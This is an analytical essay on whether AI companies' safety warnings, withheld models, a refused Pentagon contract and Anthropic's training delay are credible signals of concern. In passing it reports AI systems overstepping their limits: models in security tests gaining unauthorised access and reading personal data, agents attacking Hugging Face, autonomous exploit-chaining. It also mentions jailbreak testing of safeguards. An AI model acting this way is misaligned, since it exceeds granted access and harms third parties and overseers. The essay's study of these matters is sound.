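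- A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a model's deployment, or deter it, if the tests showed unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.
- A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it under government licence and inspection.
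- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

This proposal resembles the one Altman made in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. It also goes further than SB 1047, and Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove most of that bill's penalties that applied before any harm occurred. The essay's explanation for the change is reasonable, since evidence of danger had accumulated. But a company that had preferred weaker rules when regulation was likely to pass would give the same explanation. In June 2026, Congress was not close to passing such a law.

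The proposal would not stop a race by itself. The power it describes applies to deployment, so a developer could presumably keep training stronger models and using them for its own research unless the law treated internal use as deployment. Amodei accepts that governments may later need harsher measures if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

### The regulatory capture objection

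Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they govern. A large AI developer might ask regulators to require expensive tests because start-ups can't afford them, or because it already runs them and its rivals would have to catch up. Karpf made this complaint about Amodei's later proposals.

Some of the policies Anthropic asks for would benefit its business. When it announced its second gift, Anthropic called for tighter controls on chip exports and for curbs on "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. Both measures would hold back its Chinese competitors. A company with no concern about catastrophe would want them just as much, so Anthropic's support for them is almost no evidence of its concern, even if they are good policy.

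The testing proposal is harder to explain as regulatory capture. Its threshold would spare small companies, and the power to block a release would first affect the company with the most capable model, which has often been Anthropic. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic conceded when announcing its first gift that effective governance means more scrutiny of companies. The capture argument also has trouble explaining the response to SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta could all have afforded to comply, and if costly safety rules mainly protect big developers from small ones, they should have supported the bill.

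Knowing who bears a rule's cost would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a testing rule costs a company $20 million a year but burdens its rivals so much that the company gains $50 million in business from them. It comes out $30 million ahead, so it would support the rule even if it didn't care about safety. Suppose another rule costs the company $500 million and brings it no business. Supporting that rule makes sense only if the company values the extra safety, or the reputation for wanting it, at more than $500 million.

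For Anthropic, a limit on using AI to do AI research would be a rule of the second kind. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It already wants outsiders to test for dangers from such research, which is less than asking for a limit. Anthropic could also provide good evidence by continuing to support a bill after legislators had removed the parts it liked, or by asking them to make a bill stricter where Anthropic was weakest. Its conduct over SB 1047 is evidence of the opposite, since it asked for a milder bill and then gave that bill lukewarm support. For Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, the equivalent would be supporting strict rules on releasing weights.

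### What safety statements cost under the law

Outsiders can rarely punish a company for breaking a promise or exaggerating how careful it is. A law can add penalties, as California's SB 53 does for two requirements. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

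Zhu points out that the duty to justify changes leaves a gap, because a justification explains why a framework changed, but readers need a list of what changed to hold a company to its commitments. In a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in wording very close to the California law's. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers replaced a framework file with changed text at the same web address or under the same version number.

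The ban on misleading statements is also narrower than it sounds, because it exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. A $1 million penalty is trivial for these companies, and the larger threat is that an investigation could expose internal messages. The ban also gives lawyers a reason to replace "we will" with "we may", since a vague promise is hard to break. If companies respond that way, the remaining firm commitments will be better evidence than before, but there will be fewer of them.

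The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broader federal ban on deception. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic one day after technology leaders had signed the voluntary accord at the White House. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a document demand that ran to more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that it asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

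The request for marketing materials matters most here because deception law covers claims like the one Anthropic's spokesperson made in September, that the company has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. A careless company takes a bigger risk than a careful one when it makes such a claim, which is the condition for a costly signal. A warning that AI might kill everyone is unlikely to get a company sued. In practice, the penalty for a deceptive claim is uncertain. For a first deceptive statement, the FTC usually gets an order and can seek fines only if the company later breaks it. The agency has not publicly accused either company of deception. An investigation can also reflect politics, and the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

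### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives the same day, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

A company is liable to buyers of its shares if the prospectus contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that readers need, even if the company meant no harm. The directors, the executives who sign the prospectus and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated carefully. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued in September that this liability would finally make talk of extinction expensive for Anthropic. It predicted that the company would describe the danger in terms of regulation, reputation and liability.

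The prediction was half right. The filing warns outright of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges, as Nolan reports, that this concern exists "within our organization". But Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes several passages that begin with systems escaping control and end with harm to "our business". The filing and the public warnings compare as follows:

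| Subject | In public | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Amodei: 10% to 25%. Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade | Risks that could be "existential" without enough safeguards and oversight; press reports quote no figure |
| Control of future models | Hubinger: no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Capabilities may outrun safety measures, and the ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
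| Agents acting alone | Amodei: within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm that takes over the internet | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |

The public statements are similar in substance to the prospectus, but blunter and more exact. Anthropic could defend the difference, because a personal guess does not belong in a financial document. But an investor who read only the prospectus would not learn how likely Anthropic's chief executive thinks the worst outcome is.

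The law also encourages companies to disclose risks they don't take seriously. A company may have to compensate investors if a risk it left out comes true, but it faces almost no penalty for listing one it privately thinks absurd. Lawyers therefore tell companies to list everything. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the people who signed it fear the risk.

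Anthropic's risk disclosure still has some value as evidence, because other companies faced the same law and wrote less. SpaceX, which includes Musk's AI business, had gone public in June, and Musk's public estimate of the danger is about as high as Amodei's. SpaceX's risk factors filled 38 pages, compared with Anthropic's 93, and Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". However, AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business, because SpaceX also sells rockets and internet access.

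The filing's admissions about Anthropic's own conduct are more useful than its warnings about AI in general. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to take administrator control, change settings and read someone's personal information. The draft also said that the returns on safety spending were unclear and stressed the need to keep releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Those statements describe the pressure on Anthropic's future decisions, and it had no marketing reason to make them.

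Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law does not require that disclosure, and people who never bought shares have no claim under prospectus rules if a model harms them. Nolan quotes the filing's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

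The warning in Anthropic's prospectus did not deter investors. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. That 17% rise suggests that Anthropic could have charged more even with the warning, though nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it.

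## Withheld models and a refused contract

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up sales, and one that rejects a customer's terms may lose the contract. Either choice can look like a costly signal of concern, but companies also withhold products because they cannot meet demand or because scarcity attracts attention.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to produce fake news, spam and phishing messages, or to impersonate others online. OpenAI therefore published only a version about 8% of the full model's size. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that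 some researchers could reproduce the model.

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised a common complaint among academics that the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia argued that the decision hurt students and poorly funded researchers but would hardly stop malicious people from building a copy. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm.

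OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied the risks. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and that of a version half the size at 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

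The lack of misuse does not show that the warning was insincere. A precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes, and until November the public had only the smaller versions. The withholding is weak evidence of concern, mainly because OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, so it lost no revenue by waiting, and the announcement made it famous. A laboratory that only wanted publicity could have done the same, but it would have had less reason to spend nine months working with outsiders and then publish results that made its own warning look exaggerated. The follow-up is therefore better evidence of concern than the announcement.

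The precaution may not have helped much, even if it was sincere. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

### What Mythos Preview could do, and who got it

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally.

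The stated danger was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. It did most of this without human guidance.

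The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started inside them, so these results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

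Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

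Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sooner than that, in the same spring, and it completed the first of AISI's simulations in three of ten attempts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, on 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement.

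How much revenue Anthropic gave up by waiting depends on how much spare computing capacity it had. If a general release would have brought in an extra $1 billion a year, nine weeks of waiting cost about $170 million. But if Anthropic had no spare capacity, it would have had to take computing power from other paying customers. If a chip earned $1.00 running an older Claude model and would have earned $1.20 running Mythos, waiting cost only 20 cents. The free usage was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Anthropic valued it at its own prices and because giving it away introduced some very large customers to the product.

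### Danger, computing capacity or marketing

Each of the three usual explanations for the restricted release leads an outsider to expect something different:

| Explanation | Timing of a public release | Who gets early access | Later releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | When safeguards work | Those who can fix the flaws | The riskiest abilities stay restricted |
| Limited computing capacity | When the model is cheaper to run or chips arrive | Those who will pay most | Restrictions end as capacity grows |
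| Marketing | While people are still talking about it | Famous names | Restrictions fade once they have attracted attention |
| What happened | After nine weeks, with new safeguards and at less than half the price | Makers of critical software, many of them famous and rich | Anthropic released one version to everyone and kept another restricted |

There is good evidence that capacity mattered. In draft announcements leaked in March, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release, according to The Decoder. The drafts also warned of serious cybersecurity risks (Fortune, 2026), so Anthropic was giving both reasons before the launch. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that Anthropic was already short of computing power. It adds that restricting access made it harder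 for rivals to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers, which helped Anthropic keep its prices high. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge separately until it had enough capacity.

In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing computing power as well as security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. This reply is weak evidence that capacity was not the obstacle to wider access, since Anthropic wanted permission to expand and 70 companies need far less capacity than the general public.

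A better objection is that a company short of chips can ration them by price. Anthropic could have sold Mythos to anyone willing to pay $125 per million tokens, without asking what software they maintained. A shortage also can't explain why only approved organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June alongside Fable 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which anyone could buy at the same price, but with some safeguards lifted. In October Anthropic was still making security professionals apply for fuller access.

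Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing to offer a similar model to only a small set of companies. Simon Willison, who sells neither model, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. AISI's tests show that the model's abilities are real, though an accurate warning can still be effective advertising.

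The speed of the public release is the best argument for the marketing explanation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was selling a public version less than three months after it had found no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, so the release did not reverse its position. But nine weeks gave defenders little time. In its account of the expanded project, Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching the many flaws its models found.

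Fable 5's safeguards passed most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat them for rewards and found no universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden request. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. A company that cared only about the danger would probably have let AISI finish testing before launch.

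Two days later, according to Fortune, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the government that Amazon's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either new model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic maintained that the researchers' technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Even if that is right, the shutdown shows that frightening people is a risky way to advertise, because a government that believes the warnings may take the product off the market.

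Another of Fable 5's restrictions could serve safety or profit equally well. Anthropic initially made the model less useful for developing frontier language models, in a way users could not see, and wrote that it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* notes that Anthropic later made the restriction visible to users, and reads the original policy as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build such models. A company with no interest in safety would also want to hinder its rivals, so the restriction is almost no evidence of concern.

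The model's danger best explains why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted after June, while a shortage of computing power probably explains part of the wait before then. The original restriction is stronger evidence of worry if an unworried company would have been less likely to impose it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of worried developers would withhold a model this good at hacking. If half of unworried developers would also withhold it, because they were short of chips or feared lawsuits, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and an outsider who was 30% confident that the developer was worried should move to about 41%. If only 20% of unworried developers would withhold it, the ratio is 4 and the outsider should move to about 63%.

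### The Pentagon's terms

A company unworried about catastrophe would have had much less reason to act as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

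The Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop military contractors from using a company's products in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, though Altman said the agreement protected the same two principles. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard.

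The negotiations ended without a deal, but the penalty was less complete than the announcement implied. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, though in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. By May other agencies were seeking exceptions to avoid being bound by what a person quoted by Axios called "effectively a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". The Next Web reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos while the Pentagon opposed the company.

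This refusal is better evidence than the Mythos restriction. Anthropic knew the threatened penalty in advance, no shortage forced it to refuse, and two rivals facing the same customer agreed to terms. The refusal brought some benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart that weekend, and the refusal may also have helped with hiring, since many AI researchers dislike military work. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on those benefits outweighing a government blacklist.

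The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, not extinction, so it shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss to keep a stated principle, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would do so to prevent a catastrophe. In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on the grounds that less careful developers would carry on. The same argument applied to the Pentagon, which could buy from OpenAI instead, but Anthropic still refused its demands. One possible reason is that leaving the frontier would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a government customer. Another is that its leaders thought they must not take part in what the Pentagon wanted, whatever anyone else did, but judged pausing by whether it would lower the overall risk.

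Anthropic had also narrowed its limits. In June 2024 it began making exceptions to its usage rules so that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. OpenAI had removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses that January. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024, despite a general ban on military use, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. A company can come to think that democracies need the technology, so these changes don't prove that anyone had abandoned a principle. But Meta, whose leaders play down the risk of extinction, loosened its rules much as the three companies whose leaders warn of it did. Up to that point, an outsider could not have used those warnings to predict which companies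 would turn down military work.

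## Anthropic's call to slow down and its six-week training delay

A developer that withholds a finished model can still train the next one at full speed. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. It is a bigger sacrifice than withholding a model because rivals may use the time to catch up. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading developers began calling for pacing, and in November Anthropic delayed a training run.

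### What the staff asked for

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. Their one request was that the US government back an international effort to work out how the world could deliberately slow automated AI research, including the technical methods and rules this would need.

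They did not ask for a slowdown, and they asked nothing of their own employers. ABC13's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, went further than the text and reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. But one signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment that the companies should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily.

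According to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

Anthropic employees supplied 47% of the signatures although Google and Meta employ far more people, which suggests that concern is more common among Anthropic's staff. But an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, so the signature is weaker evidence of conviction than one from Meta, whose leaders have often downplayed the danger. The 267 people who signed anonymously may have thought signing was risky. The letter did not require the companies themselves to give anything up.

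### Two essays and four steps

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei thought every developer should act as if this had happened to it. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

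Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The other two are conditional commitments at most, because they would slow Anthropic only if others slowed too. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". That gives rivals a good reason to agree, but it also means that Anthropic gave up little by calling for it. Altman called for slower development the same month, and Musk replied that "Dario is right", but neither man gave anything up or committed himself to anything by saying so.

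The sequel, published on 30 November, proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was doing on its own. Besides the evaluators, Anthropic had taken or promised three steps:

- It delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
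- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were good enough.
- It promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Press reports sometimes confused the training delay with the release hold. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six-week delay as a delay to a public release, but it applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet trained. The release hold applies to finished models and has no announced end date. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that customers can still use the current models. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model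 while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

| Item | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter | Statement | Binds no company |
| Altman's and Musk's support for slowing down | Statement | Binds neither company |
| Amodei's proposals for legislation | Statement | Congress has not adopted them |
| Industry-wide and international limits | Conditional commitment | Depends on rivals and governments |
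| Embedded evaluators | Unilateral commitment | METR has started work and published findings; Anthropic has also engaged Accenture and SecureBio |
| Training delay | Unilateral act | Under way until at least January |
| Release hold | Unilateral act | In force |
| 14-day wait | Unilateral commitment | Announced as an experiment |

OpenAI has matched part of the first step. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI also signed the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company could keep that pledge by giving testers only a finished model, which is much less access than an employee has. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in 2026, but there is no public sign that it has adopted a waiting period like Anthropic's.

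### What the delay cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. It would use up about 15% of a nine-month lead over a Chinese rival.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on what it would otherwise have done in those six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. If so, it gave up almost nothing, but outsiders can't check because they can't see its training schedule. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would expose a sham, which is plausible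 because hundreds of employees had signed the July letter. Anthropic also now has public shareholders, who can sue over materially false statements. But neither safeguard helps much if the delay is real and simply fits what Anthropic already planned to do.

The staff transfers are harder than the delay to explain as convenient scheduling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came mainly from the teams that make its models more capable. If they stay in their new jobs, Anthropic will still be without their work on capabilities after the training run starts, so the transfers may turn out to be a larger sacrifice than the delay.

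Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Rumours were also circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their models had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. We can't tell how much of the rise came from the delay and how much from the encryption news, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. If investors did like the delay itself, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up money.

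### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated how long Anthropic's steps would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was that the training delay would postpone them by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic is still doing research during the delay. It can improve its existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. It loses only six weeks of research help from a somewhat better model. For a much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's, suppose the new model would speed up research by 7%. In 42 days without it, Anthropic would fall behind by about three days' work, which it could make up in slightly less than three days once it had the model.

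The 14-day wait is shorter but would slow progress more if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to each new frontier model. It would also have the most effect when AI does most of the research. If every new model doubled the speed of research, waiting two weeks to use each one would delay research by one week, so the total delay would be two weeks after two models and four weeks after four. The AI Futures Project's median estimates are similar. It estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

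Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions from a model of events that have no close precedent.

By Amodei's own standard, these are small gains. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and four weeks is about 8% of one year. Anthropic is also speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the old rate, a company that stopped all research for six weeks would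 still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

The two or three days are evidence about whether the delay was adequate, but they are weak evidence about whether Anthropic was sincere. A developer that gives up a lot for a delay that barely improves safety is probably still worried about catastrophe, unless it knew the delay would barely help. Anthropic's sincerity is hard to judge here because neither what it gave up by delaying nor how much safety it expected to gain is public.

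The estimate also leaves out the benefit Amodei claimed for the delay. Better security makes a model harder to steal whenever it arrives, and better alignment could make it less dangerous even if it arrives only three days late. A six-week delay could therefore reduce risk by more than the estimate implies. But Amodei did not say what Anthropic would have to achieve before starting the run. He said it would wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the judgement to Anthropic. A published test, with results METR could check, would have let outsiders tell whether the extra time had made the model safer.

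### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can follow a model's training, talk to employees and see how the company makes decisions, while ordinary outside testers see the model for a limited time. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, and considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei made his commitment. The commitment was therefore less new than it seemed, but the earlier date also shows that Anthropic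 began giving METR access before it could get any publicity for doing so.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company worried about catastrophe would want to withhold such information, but so would one that only wanted to protect its lead.

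METR was nevertheless free to publish its main conclusions, including a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This published disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than any description of the arrangement. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

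Accenture, a consulting firm, is a weaker check. Anthropic is paying it directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). If Accenture published a harsh report, it could lose Anthropic as a client and strain its relationship with Anthropic as a supplier. When Anthropic announced the deal, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither existed yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and $1 billion is about 1.2% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

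A more basic weakness is that the evaluators have access because Anthropic chooses to give it. Anthropic could withdraw this commitment, as it withdrew its promise to pause, and evaluators cannot stop a training run. To address this, Amodei says the law should require every frontier developer to admit them. Until it does, their main power is to tell the public that something is wrong. The public could also take an abrupt end to their access as a warning.

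### Self-interest and the timing

Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic fits some of the unilateral steps better than others. Securing the weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Better misuse classifiers help protect its sales, since government restrictions in June led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 for more than two weeks. A company with no fear of catastrophe could have taken either precaution. The 14-day wait is harder to explain this way, because it keeps Anthropic's researchers from using their best tool and brings in no customers. It would be the best evidence of the four steps if Anthropic kept it up, but it is an experiment, and 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

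Amodei also prefers the kind of regulation that suits Anthropic. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that developers use for AI research, but is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack adequate safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. It would also favour the company with the best safeguards, and Anthropic presumably expects to be that company. Lifland prefers limits on computing power because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak for regulators to avoid contested judgements about whether a model is safe enough.

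Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing on 19 November and announced the training delay 11 days later, when it already had the investors' money. Announcing the delay before the sale would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have put some of the $81 billion at risk. Investors' reaction suggests the risk might have been small, but Anthropic could not have known this beforehand. Anthropic's need for money may explain why it did not delay the listing, but not why it announced the training delay afterwards.

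A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took office, and feared a trick. Democrats had made AI regulation a priority, so a developer hoping to avoid strict rules would have had good reason to look responsible then. But in the essay that revealed the delay, Amodei also asked for stricter rules, which a company that only wanted to prevent regulation probably would not have done. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further.

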